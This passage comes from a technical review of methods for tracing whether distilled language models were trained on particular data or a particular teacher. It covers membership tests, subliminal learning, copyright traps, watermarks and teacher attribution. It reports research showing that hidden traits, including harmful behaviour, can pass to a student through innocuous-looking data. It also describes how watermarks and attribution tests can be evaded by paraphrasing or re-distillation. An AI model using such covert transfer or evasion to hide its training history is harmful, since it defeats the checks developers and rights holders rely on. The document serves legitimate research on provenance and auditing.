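In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) kept the teacher's training data separate from the data used for distillation. They split 11,000 instructions and answers at random, trained the teacher on one half and distilled the student using the other. They then tested whether they could tell from the student which examples were in the teacher's half. The experiment covered six distillation methods, seven membership tests and three older model families (GPT-2, OPT and LLAMA-2).

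The highest AUC was 0.83, so a student can carry a detectable trace of data that only its teacher saw. But the tests were much worse at low false positive rates. At a 1% false positive rate, averaged across tests and methods, they caught only about 1.6% of the examples the teacher had trained on for GPT-2 students and 1.8% for OPT students, which is 55% and 84% better than chance. If the probability that the teacher used an example started at 50%, a positive result would raise it to 61% or 65%. The best tests did better, and the tests generally detected less in smaller students than in larger ones.

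Training on the teacher's written answers again carried over more than most other methods, especially at low false positive rates. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the teacher sometimes repeats private training text in its answers. They also had each model try to reproduce up to 32 tokens of the private examples. For 11.35% of samples, the student reproduced the same number of tokens as the teacher. The paper's introduction overstates this result by saying that students memorised 11.35% of the samples the teacher memorised.

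On these results, the newspaper has a weak case against Developer B. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is the closest to the newspaper's situation, and in it the student usually kept too weak a trace of any single example to support an accusation. Developer A also paraphrased the articles before the teacher was trained on them, a step that none of these experiments included.

### Comparing whole sets of images

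Pooling evidence, as dataset inference does for text, also works on distilled image models. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. This is slow, so developers often distil the model into a student that produces an image in one step. In *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on half of each of three image collections, and students only on images the teachers generated. Three existing tests for individual images worked on the teachers but fell to near chance on the students.

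The team then compared whole sets of images. A model trained on a particular sample of faces tends to generate faces slightly closer to that sample than to other faces from the same collection, and the student picks up this tilt from the teacher's images. To measure it, Li and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets X and Y based on a similarity score k for pairs of images:

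MMD² = average k within X + average k within Y − 2 · average k between X and Y

Suppose the average similarity is 0.50 within the student's images, 0.52 within the disputed set and 0.49 between the two. Then MMD² is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.04. Suppose a set of images known not to be in the training data also has an average similarity of 0.52 within itself, but 0.47 with the student's images. Its MMD² is 0.08. The disputed set is closer to the student's images, which is evidence that the teacher trained on it. The test repeats this comparison on many random subsets and measures how often the disputed set is closer.

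Accuracy was close to 100% when all the disputed images had been in the teacher's training set, and about 92% when only 30% had. With 600 disputed images and 1,200 for comparison, accuracy was 83%. The method can't determine whether a single image was in the teacher's training set, and the team assumed the examiner had the student's weights.

As with text, the biggest practical obstacle may be finding a suitable comparison set. Li and colleagues had an ideal one because they split each collection at random. But an artist who compares a portfolio with other people's work could get a positive result just because the model learned a similar style from someone else. Li and colleagues caution that a statistical match is evidence of influence, not necessarily legal proof of infringement. They tested only image models, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a language model distilled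 from paraphrased news.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits that have no visible connection to its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student on number sequences generated by a teacher that favoured owls, and the student came to favour owls too. Researchers usually give the teacher an instruction such as "You love owls", have it continue lists like "192, 437, 362", and discard any output that contains anything but numbers. The student never sees the instruction. Cloud and colleagues found that harmful behaviour could pass to a student in the same way.

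They also concluded that the teacher and student had to share a base model. Their theoretical explanation is that, when both start from the same weights, training on the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found that the effect can occur without a shared base model but is usually far weaker. They trained many pairs of small models and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than every control did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in different orders, only 19% did, with a median increase of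 0.8 points.

Researchers also disagree about how the training method affects subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning and often faded when the student's system prompt (its standing instructions) differed between training and testing. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the effect is specific to LoRA, and argues that it grows with anything that restricts how freely the student can fit its data, including LoRA, penalties on large weight changes and a larger dataset. After training on about 26,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the most restrictive form of LoRA. Full fine-tuning could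 also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning.

A reader would find nothing about owls or cats in the number sequences, but part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. The random numbers produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. An examiner could compare the number frequencies in the sequences with those from an unbiased copy of the teacher, but would first have to know which model the teacher was.

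Paraphrases can carry traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model that preferred a particular animal to paraphrase unrelated text. Training a student on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference transferred even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicates the effect in a Llama model, using paraphrases to transfer a preference for tigers. In the running case, Developer A's teacher could pick up traits from the model that paraphrased the archive, even though the training files would look like ordinary rewritten news.

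Reading the data can sometimes reveal a teacher's preference. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions and filters remove any mention of its preference, but Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often still spot subtle traces of it in the answers. These traces may also explain why the preference can pass between different model families in that experiment. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that can identify and prevent the transfer of hidden traits, and reports subliminal learning in all eight new fine-tuning tasks tested.

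These experiments mostly test simple preferences. Nature Asia reports, in a summary of the journal version of Cloud and colleagues' work, that the researchers consider this a limitation and that the mechanism remains unclear. None of the experiments shows that a teacher can pass the contents of a news archive to a student through unrelated numbers. Subliminal learning matters for provenance mainly because a teacher can influence a student through files that contain no readable sign of that influence. An examiner who finds nothing suspicious in a dataset therefore can't rule that teacher out.

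## Marks placed in data before it is used

The tests described so far look for traces that training happens to leave. A publisher or a model provider can instead put a mark in its text before anyone trains on it, then test a suspect model for the mark. This avoids the hardest part of membership inference, which is finding suitable comparison texts. Suppose a publisher lists 1,000 equally plausible marks and picks one at random, leaving the other 999 for comparison. If a model never trained on the marked text, the chosen mark has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring highest.

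Publishers can mark source data, and model providers can mark their models' outputs. In the running case, the newspaper could have marked its archive, and Developer A could have marked the teacher's answers. The newspaper's mark would reach the student only if it survived both the paraphrase and the distillation. Developer A's mark would only have to survive Developer B's training, but it would link the student to the teacher, not to the archive.

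| Mark | Who holds the secret | What the test needs | What the mark should survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap sequence (an odd string repeated in the text) | Publisher | Token probabilities | Direct training, small edits |
| Invented fact | Publisher | Written answers or token probabilities | Any paraphrase that keeps the fact |
| Chosen paraphrase (one of several versions of a text) | Publisher | Token probabilities | Direct training |
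| Watermark (a hidden preference among tokens) | Model provider | Written answers, though weights help greatly | Distillation |
| Antidistillation fingerprint (a watermark tuned to affect students) | Model provider | Written answers or weights | Distillation |

### Trap sequences

Mapmakers have added fictitious streets, and dictionary editors have made up names, so that anyone who copied their work would copy the error too. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to a 1.3-billion-parameter model that a partner team was training from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. They inserted machine-written sequences at random points in public-domain books, using a different sequence for each book. For comparison, they generated similar sequences and left them out of the training data.

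Ordinary membership tests on the books barely beat guessing. Traps repeated 100 times in a book were undetectable, but 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75. The AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable traps to 0.8 for the least predictable. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the experiment. A newspaper would have to hide the copies from readers or spread them over many articles.

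Developers routinely remove duplicate passages from training data, which could delete such traps by accident. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) found that changing 4 of the 100 tokens in each copy makes this very unlikely and lowers the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87. But a paraphrasing model would probably rewrite or drop a strange string. Traps also look like a poor choice for tracing synthetic data, because a model can memorise an odd string and still almost never write it. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that odd sequences designed for testing a model work less well when the examiner has only synthetic text derived from the marked data.

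### Invented facts

An invented fact doesn't depend on fixed wording. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, made up a dessert called Heritage Pie, which comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya, and had a language model write many documents about it. To test a suspect model, they measured its loss on a statement of these facts and on 1,000 control statements with other countries and ingredients:

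z = (loss on the invented fact − average control loss) ÷ standard deviation of the control losses

A z-score of −1.7 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, 256 documents about the pie, less than 0.1% of the training data, were enough to reach that score. The team then trained OLMo-7B, an existing open model, on another 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie. The z-score was −5.4, and it was still −4.6 after fine-tuning on trivia questions. The team could also detect the mark without token probabilities, by asking the fine-tuned model about the pie. Its answers contained the right country or ingredient 76.5% of the time on average.

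These experiments were small. The mark weakened when the team increased the training data from 100 million tokens to 1 billion, and large models now train on trillions, so a publisher might need many more than 1,000 documents.

There is encouraging but indirect evidence that invented facts survive rewording better than exact strings do. Cui and colleagues compared models trained on identical copies of one document about the pie with models trained on paraphrases of it. The paraphrases left a slightly weaker mark, and the difference shrank as the number of documents grew. A standard filter for exact duplicates removed about half the copies of a fixed English passage but did not remove the differently worded documents about the pie. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) plants false claims in 1% of a publisher's documents, such as one about the best method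 for network security. It reports an AUC of 0.864 under what it calls 100% paraphrasing, and attributes this to the model learning an association between topics, not just a sequence of tokens.

However, every paraphrase in Cui and colleagues' comparison was about the pie. A developer's paraphrasing model might leave out a fact unrelated to the rest of an article, and a paraphrase that removes names and numbers, like the ones Ertan and colleagues used, would delete most invented facts. Publishing false facts is also awkward for a newspaper. Cui and colleagues suggest hiding them in parts of a web page that readers don't see, but software that extracts only the visible article could miss them. *SemTrace* (2026) instead builds its marks from statements grounded in the protected document. Each bit of the mark is a choice between two factual alternatives, and the test checks which one a later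 text implies.

### Chosen paraphrases

A publisher can also mark a text through its choice of words. *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SPECTRA, in which a large language model writes ten paraphrases of each document before publication. A separate model that hasn't been trained on the document scores each version based on its least predictable tokens. The publisher releases a paraphrase that scores close to the original and keeps the original private. Some released paraphrases score slightly higher than their originals and some slightly lower, so that the selection itself doesn't look like a sign of training.

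Training a model on the released paraphrase should improve the paraphrase's score more than the original's. The examiner therefore calculates the ratio of the two scores under both the suspect model and the scoring model, then uses a paired t-test to check whether the ratios differ across the whole dataset. The test requires token probabilities and at least 100 to 150 documents.

Shetty and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens of other text plus four marked datasets, each with 216 to 500 documents. Their test detected the marked datasets with p-values from 2 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰. They report that each dataset made up less than 0.001% of the training corpus, but by their token counts it was 0.001% to 0.003% of the 5 billion tokens. The shares would be smaller if the corpus includes the model's original pretraining data.

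The p-values shouldn't be taken literally, though. When Shetty and colleagues tested the same model before it had trained on the marked data, the four p-values were 0.59, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.003. A well-calibrated test would give such a model a p-value below 0.05 only one time in 20. The test assumes that two different models would produce the same average ratio on text neither has seen, which is probably not quite true. They used a strict threshold of 10⁻⁴, and no model that hadn't trained on the marked data crossed it. But as with dataset inference, pooling magnifies any small bias, so a newspaper that tested 50,000 articles might get a very low p-value for a model that hadn't trained on them.

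Shetty and colleagues didn't test whether SPECTRA still works after the text is rewritten again. The mark is entirely in the wording, so Developer A's paraphrase would probably remove most of it. The paraphrase that adds the mark can also introduce errors. One original text said that a rugby player had captained a hockey club in its first season, and the paraphrase said he had led the club "to success".

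A publisher can have a watermarking language model paraphrase a text before publication, so that the published version carries the same kind of mark that model providers put in their outputs. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes this as a way to protect existing text.

### How a watermark works

One common scheme divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and changes the division at every token:

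1. The provider's software combines a secret key with the last two tokens to produce a random-looking number, which puts a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list.
2. The software adds a bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then picks its next token at random, as usual.
3. To test a text later, the provider uses the key to rebuild the green list at each position and counts the green tokens.

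Suppose the text so far is "The bridge is", and the teacher gives "closed" a probability of 0.7, "shut" 0.2 and "open" 0.1. If only "shut" is green, a bonus of 3 multiplies its weight by e³, or about 20, and its probability rises to 0.83. If the two preceding tokens were different, "shut" might be red, so a reader wouldn't notice the model overusing any particular word.

A passage of 100 tokens written without the key would contain 25 green tokens on average. If a passage contains 40, the p-value is about 0.0007. Longer passages give stronger evidence. The watermark is weak where the next token is nearly certain, such as in the middle of a famous quotation, because the bonus rarely changes which token the model picks.

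### Radioactivity

Radioactivity is the trace that watermarked text leaves in a model trained on it. Researchers introduced the idea for images in 2020, and Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that it also applies to language model watermarks. They used a watermarked Llama 2 model to write 100,000 instructions and answers, then fine-tuned a Llama 1 model on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text.

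The usual watermark test works poorly on the student's answers. Each pair of tokens has its own unrelated green list for the next token, so the student learns to prefer green tokens only after pairs that appeared in its training data. The team therefore scored only tokens that followed pairs common in the teacher's watermarked text. When they had the student's weights, they ran the teacher's text through the student and checked how often its predicted next token was green.

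The strength of the evidence depended on access to the student and on whether the provider had kept copies of the outputs it sold:

| | Student's weights | Student's answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Provider kept the outputs | p < 10⁻³⁰ with 1% of training text watermarked | p < 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% |
| Provider has no copies | p < 10⁻⁵ with 5% | p < 10⁻⁵ with about 10% |

If Developer B buys answers through accounts that nobody can connect to it, the bottom row describes Developer A's position. Testing with only the model's answers took roughly 10,000 queries. Further fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the trace but did not remove it. When 10% of the original training text was watermarked, the average p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

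The test can wrongly flag an innocent model if the examiner counts the same evidence twice. A student may copy a green token from the examiner's prompt, or repeat the same three tokens many times. When Sander and colleagues left out the steps that exclude such cases, the average p-value for innocent models tested through their answers was below 10⁻³⁰. With those steps, it was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

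*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger result for reasoning traces, the worked steps a model writes before its final answer. Its key gives each candidate token a random-looking number R between 0 and 1, instead of putting some tokens on a green list. The software then picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability under the model. Suppose "closed" has p = 0.7 and R = 0.5, and "shut" has p = 0.3 and R = 0.9. The values are 0.37 and 0.70, so the model writes "shut". Averaged over all possible keys, the model still picks "closed" 70% of the time, so the watermark doesn't favour unlikely words. TextSeal alternates between two keys so that the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer.

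Researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter student on watermarked reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter teacher, then ran the traces through the student and scored its predictions. The detection score for each token is −ln(1 − R), which averages 1 in unmarked text and more in marked text. The student's predictions averaged 2.3, with a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰.

That result came from favourable conditions. All of the student's fine-tuning traces were watermarked, and the examiner had both the student's weights and the exact traces. A provider that logs its answers might have the traces, but a competitor is unlikely to hand over its weights voluntarily. The team also ran its test for marked text on a million Wikipedia passages and found no more false positives than intended, but this doesn't give the false positive rate of the test for whether a student was trained on such text.

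Both experiments trained the student on the teacher's written answers. A provider can instead train a watermark into a model's weights, so that the watermark also affects the model's probabilities. *MarkTune* (2025) tested this by training a student of the same size to match a watermarked teacher's probabilities. The test detected the watermark in 98.2% of the teacher's outputs and 91.6% of the student's. *MarkTune* didn't test smaller students.

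*Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that a student model's earlier training and its tendency to rephrase can greatly weaken or remove ordinary watermarks. That pessimism may partly reflect the weakness of the usual test on a student's answers. The paper proposes marks designed for particular tasks. For example, a provider can arrange the training data so that a student always puts text in a poetic style into a chosen category.

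### Choosing tokens for their effect on a student

A green list gives every green token the same bonus, including ones that a student is unlikely to learn from. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, choose the bonus according to how much training on a token should increase a student's later use of green tokens. The provider doesn't know what the student will be, so it uses a small proxy model to estimate the effect. The adjustment for token t is

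Δ(t) = q(t) · (1 − L) if t is green, and −q(t) · L if t is red

Here q(t) is the proxy's probability for token t, and L is its total probability for all green tokens. The provider multiplies the adjustment by a chosen strength and adds the result to the teacher's score for that token.

Suppose the proxy gives "closed" a probability of 0.6, "shut" 0.3 and "barred" 0.1, and the last two are green. L is 0.4, so the adjustments are −0.24 for "closed", +0.18 for "shut" and +0.06 for "barred". An ordinary green list would favour "shut" and "barred" equally, but the fingerprint favours "shut" more because the proxy already gives it a higher probability. The team expects this to teach a student more for the same loss of quality.

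The loss of quality can still be large. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a mild fingerprint left the teacher's accuracy at about 80%, and a strong one reduced it to about 40%. For their main test of error rates, Xu and colleagues compared a fingerprint that left accuracy at 67% with a green list that left it at 66%. They trained 100 students on marked answers for each method and 100 on unmarked answers. In the most realistic case, the examiner had only the student's answers, not its training data, and the student and the proxy came from different model families. The fingerprint identified 55% of marked students with no false positives, compared with 24% for the green list.

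The test produced no false positives on 100 innocent students, but with so few students the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The method's p-value formula also limits false positives in theory, and the experiments were consistent with it. Few providers would accept such a drop in accuracy for all their customers. Xu and colleagues expect providers to fingerprint only requests that look like distillation attempts, but the test becomes weaker as the marked share of the student's training data falls.

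### Removal and imitation

Paraphrasing watermarked answers before training can largely erase the mark that a student model would otherwise inherit. *CORE-BREW* (2026), which presents a more robust watermark, acknowledges that enough rewriting can destroy most token-based marks, including its own. *PASA* (2026) ties its watermark to meaning instead, and the mark survived paraphrasing by another model better than the alternatives did. After strong reordering, two older methods designed to withstand edits caught only 11.5% and 13.5% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. These tests were run on the marked text itself, and a student trained on the paraphrases would probably carry a weaker trace.

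Failing to find a mark is therefore weak evidence of innocence. If an examiner starts from a 50% probability that Developer B distilled the teacher, a negative result from a test that detects 55% of marked students lowers it only to 31%. The probability should fall by less if Developer B might have paraphrased the answers first. The examiner would also have to know that the teacher's answers were watermarked at the time.

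A positive result can be strong evidence that a model trained on marked text, but not of how its developer got the text. People post chatbot answers online, and contractors sometimes use chatbots to write training examples, so a developer can train on another company's watermarked output by accident. Xu and colleagues note that earlier research suggests someone could also imitate a watermark in text that the provider's model did not generate. A developer who trained on the imitation could then appear to have distilled a model it had never used.

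The provider making the accusation usually holds the key. It could falsely implicate a model by trying many keys or many versions of the test and reporting only the best result. To guard against this, the provider could deposit the key and the exact test with a third party before releasing any marked text, and let an independent examiner run the test. The examiner should repeat it with many random keys that nobody has used. If those keys also produce tiny p-values, the test is faulty. Evidence from billing records or query logs that Developer B bought answers from the teacher would make accidental exposure or imitation much less likely.

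Marks can't help trace text that was public before anyone marked it. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge this limit for SPECTRA, and it also applies to the other methods. If the newspaper starts marking its archive today, it can detect only the use of copies made from now on, and a developer can still train on older, unmarked copies.

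## Identifying the model that supplied synthetic training data

A watermark can reveal that a student model was trained on a teacher model's answers only if the teacher's developer added it before selling them. Without a watermark, an examiner can still compare the student with a candidate pool, a list of models that might have been the teacher. The examiner asks every candidate the same questions and looks for the one whose answers the student appears to have learned to imitate. This can work because a student learns patterns of layout, phrasing and reasoning from its teacher, and these affect its answers to questions it never trained on.

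### Comparing the student with an earlier version

The obvious approach is to run each candidate's answers through the student and see which get the lowest loss. But some models write plain text that almost any model predicts well. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with a reference model, ideally a version of the student from before the suspected distillation. They score each answer from a candidate as

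score = loss under the reference model − loss under the student

and pick the candidate with the highest average score. Suppose one candidate's answer has a loss of 1.9 under the reference model and 1.4 under the student, and another's has losses of 1.2 and 1.1. The second answer has the lower loss under the student, but it was easy to predict all along. The scores are 0.5 and 0.1, so the test picks the first candidate.

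The calculation is the same as in the ratio test for membership, but the examiner uses new answers from each candidate that the student never saw, and measures how well the student predicts that candidate's way of writing. The examiner can generate as many answers as needed and average over hundreds of them. The test requires token probabilities from the student and the reference model, but only written answers from the candidates.

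Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models separately on about 1,000 answers from each of three teachers: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights. They did this with each of two sets of mathematics questions, which produced 24 students, and kept the 19 that improved at mathematics. They tested each student with the question set it hadn't trained on. The pool of candidate teachers contained the three actual teachers and a Gemma model from Google that had taught none of the students.

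The test identified the right teacher for all 19 students. The student's loss alone identified it for only two, both taught by Llama. In another experiment with one of the small models, the test worked after the student had trained on just 32 answers.

To check that this wasn't luck, the team measured how often the true teacher scored highest on a single question and compared this with the 25% expected from guessing among four candidates. The p-values ranged from 3.5 × 10⁻⁷¹ to 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹. The smallest is the chance of guessing correctly 200 times in a row. However, the team calculated these p-values by assuming that an unrelated model would favour each candidate equally often. In practice, a model that learned from none of them will usually resemble one more than the others. Rawat and colleagues acknowledge that, with about 200 questions, even a negligible difference between the top two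 candidates can be statistically significant for a model that was not distilled.

The team also tested seven public models whose developers had openly trained them on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The test picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven models, but for none of them when the team removed R1's reasoning and used only its final answers. This is a serious limitation, because some providers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. Unusual instructions to the teacher also weakened the test. When the team had Llama answer in a customised format, the test identified Llama as the teacher for half of the students. This rose to three quarters after the team showed each candidate some of the student's own answers to imitate.

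### When the teacher may not be in the pool

A test that always picks the best match will pick the wrong model if the real teacher isn't on the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore added a second test based on the margin between the top two average scores. The examiner names a teacher only if the same candidate comes first on both question sets and the margin is significantly above a threshold on both.

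To measure false positives, the team removed each student's true teacher from the pool and reran the test. The test produced no false positives when the team set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, but it wrongly matched five of the 19 students to a candidate when the team used only students of other teachers. With the true teacher in the pool, the test detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models, Qwen and GPT-OSS, but only one of the seven Llama students.

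At those rates, a positive result with an unfamiliar teacher would raise the probability that the accusation is right from 50% to only about 72%. Using a single threshold for all cases didn't work either. The threshold that best suited the small students gave correct results in 65 of 76 comparisons on them, but in only 15 of 28 on the seven public models. To set the threshold, an examiner would probably have to train several students on the suspected teacher's answers first.

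### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to three models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. The clearest result was for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Compared with a preview version from November 2024, the final version from March 2025 had moved closest to DeepSeek-R1, by a wide margin on both question sets. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, between the two versions, so the timing is consistent with R1 being a teacher.

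OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top of the candidate sources for DeepSeek-R1. The team had a separate test for o1, whose answers contain unusually many special characters. They measured how well each model predicted o1's answers, once with these characters intact and once with plain-text codes in their place. A model that learned from o1 should predict the altered version less well. The average difference between the two scores was 0.937 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.057 to 0.073 for four students that the team had trained on o1's answers and at most 0.037 for nine models with no expected link to o1.

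The size of this difference depends heavily on the reference model, so it may be weaker evidence than it looks. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference was 0.32 with a smaller GPT-OSS model as the reference and 0.83 with GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model. The reference for R1 was also an older and much smaller model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B. Some of R1's result may therefore reflect how language models changed between the two, including how often special characters appear in their training data.

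For GPT-OSS, the main test ranked DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview as the most likely teachers, but Rawat and colleagues consider it highly uncertain that OpenAI distilled a Chinese model. R1 and QwQ may have been trained on outputs that resemble o1's, and o1 is also a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS. The test tends to score o1 too low because OpenAI hides its full reasoning, which makes the available o1 text a poor reference. The team describes all three analyses as preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also gave the group funding, so independent replication of the DeepSeek result would be especially valuable.

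### Using grammar alone

An outside examiner may not have token probabilities or an early version of the student model. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called SCOUT that needs only written answers. It replaces every word with its part of speech, so "let me start" becomes "verb, pronoun, verb", and then counts sequences of three to five of these tags. The patterns differ between models. Llama-3.3 often uses numbered step headings, Qwen3-8B often writes "let me", and GPT-OSS drops subjects and articles from its reasoning.

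SCOUT works in three steps:

1. The examiner averages the counts for each candidate into a profile, and drops the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates.
2. The examiner measures how far the student's answers are from each profile, using one minus the cosine similarity.
3. The examiner adjusts each distance for how close the other candidates are to that profile:

Z = (student's average distance − other candidates' average distance) ÷ standard deviation of the other candidates' distances

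The test picks the candidate with the lowest Z. Suppose the student's distance is 0.30 from one candidate and 0.28 from another. The other models in the pool average 0.45 from the first candidate, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.30 from the second, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The student is therefore 3 standard deviations closer than average to the first candidate (Z = −3.0) but only half a standard deviation closer to the second (Z = −0.5), so the test picks the first. The student is slightly closer to the second only because that candidate's text is similar to that of most models in the pool.

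Developers often keep training a model after distillation, which could remove traces of its teacher. Jang and colleagues tested this on twelve public models descended from two Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Other groups had trained the twelve further, mostly with reinforcement learning, and only two of them had been trained on more of R1's answers. The team used two sets of mathematics prompts and two sets of ordinary conversation prompts, with ten candidate teachers in each pool.

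| Test | Traced to R1, mathematics prompts | Traced to R1, conversation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-based, with the model from before distillation | 12 and 12 of 12 | 0 and 4 of 12 |
| Reference-based, with the already distilled model | 3 and 3 of 12 | 2 and 2 of 12 |
| Earlier classifier using parts of speech | 9 and 9 of 12 | 1 and 1 of 12 |
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 of 12 | 12 and 12 of 12 |

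In the second row, the reference model has already learned from R1, so the comparison cancels out R1's influence and measures only the later training. An outsider who doesn't know when the distillation happened could easily pick the wrong reference in this way. SCOUT avoids this mistake because it doesn't use a reference model.

SCOUT also never picked R1 for the two Qwen models from before the distillation. But in this part of the experiment it had to choose one of ten candidates, so it had to name another model instead. For cases where the teacher may not be among the candidates, Jang and colleagues added an abstention rule, under which the examiner names the best candidate only if its Z is lower than the runner-up's by more than a threshold. They set the threshold using students other than those under test, and also required a significant result for the same candidate on both prompt sets.

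They tried both this and the reference-based test on two groups of 19 small student models, one trained on mathematics and the other on conversation. The last two columns show the number of accusations after the team removed the true teacher from the pool.

| Test and students | Correct, teacher in pool | Wrong, threshold set with that teacher's students | Wrong, threshold set without them |
|---|---|---|---|
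| Reference-based, mathematics | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Reference-based, conversation | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| SCOUT, mathematics | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| SCOUT, conversation | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

The reference-based test did worse here than in Rawat and colleagues' own experiment, which used the same design for the mathematics students. SCOUT clearly did better, though zero errors among 19 students is compatible with an underlying false positive rate of about 15%. The students also shared four base models and three teachers, so they amount to fewer than 19 independent cases. All of them had learned from another model, so the table doesn't show how often either test would flag a model trained only on human-written text.

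### Related candidates and later teachers

Both teams mostly studied students with one teacher. But developers distill each other's models, and a pool of candidate teachers may contain several that write alike. Jang and colleagues tested this with seven models distilled from R1. SCOUT picked R1 for all seven when the pool held the original ten candidates. When they added the other six R1 students to each pool, it picked R1 for only one, so it can't reliably tell a teacher from its other students. The reference-based test still picked R1 for six of the seven, but it needs the version of the student from before distillation, which may not be public.

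An examiner could accuse the wrong company if several firms have distilled Developer A's teacher, because Developer B's student may resemble one of their models as closely as it resembles the teacher. The examiner could report that the student belongs to a family of related models, but would need other evidence, such as release dates, to identify one of them as the source.

A second distillation can hide the first. Jang and colleagues took 18 students and trained each on 800 answers from a different teacher, repeating this for both alternative teachers to give 36 cases. SCOUT picked the new teacher in 16 cases after 40 answers, 33 after 120, and all 36 after 200. In a similar experiment with 1,000 new answers, they removed the second teacher from the candidate pool to see whether SCOUT would pick the first. By the end of training, it did so in 6 of 18 cases, no better than guessing among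 the three remaining candidates.

A developer could therefore evade the test without necessarily making the model worse. When the second teacher was at least as strong as the first, the students' median accuracy rose by 14 percentage points on each of two mathematics tests. Switching to a weaker teacher lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 points.

There is also a theoretical limit on any test that uses only a model's answers. Suppose an examiner must decide between two equally likely training histories. Jang and colleagues show that

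accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) ÷ 2

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two histories assign to any set of possible answers. If TV is 0.1, no test can be right more than 55% of the time, and if the two histories lead to identical answers, every test is reduced to tossing a coin. The formula doesn't say how often this happens, but it does mean that abstaining is not a finding of innocence. Jang and colleagues themselves advise against treating a match as conclusive evidence of a model's training history.

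Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their test would identify the model that wrote the answers, the model that rewrote them before training, or neither.

In the running case, an examiner might well show that Developer B's student learned from Developer A's teacher. That would contradict any claim by Developer B that it had used no other company's model, but it would not establish that the archive was upstream. If the examiner ran the same test on Developer A's teacher, the most likely match would be the model that paraphrased the articles. The test can't be extended to the archive in the same way, because an examiner can't query the newspaper's reporters for thousands of new answers. Adding the archive's articles to the pool would turn the test back into ordinary membership inference, with all the difficulties that paraphrase causes. Identifying a source model would still help the newspaper,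 because it would show whose records to ask for next.

### Copied weights and image models

A developer can also copy a model's weights and fine-tune them instead of training on its answers, and detecting this requires a different test. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, rely on the fact that models memorize recent training data slightly better than older data. The method is named after palimpsests, parchments on which earlier writing shows faintly beneath later text. The original developer measures how probable each of its training passages is under the suspect model, then calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the order in which the passages appeared in training.

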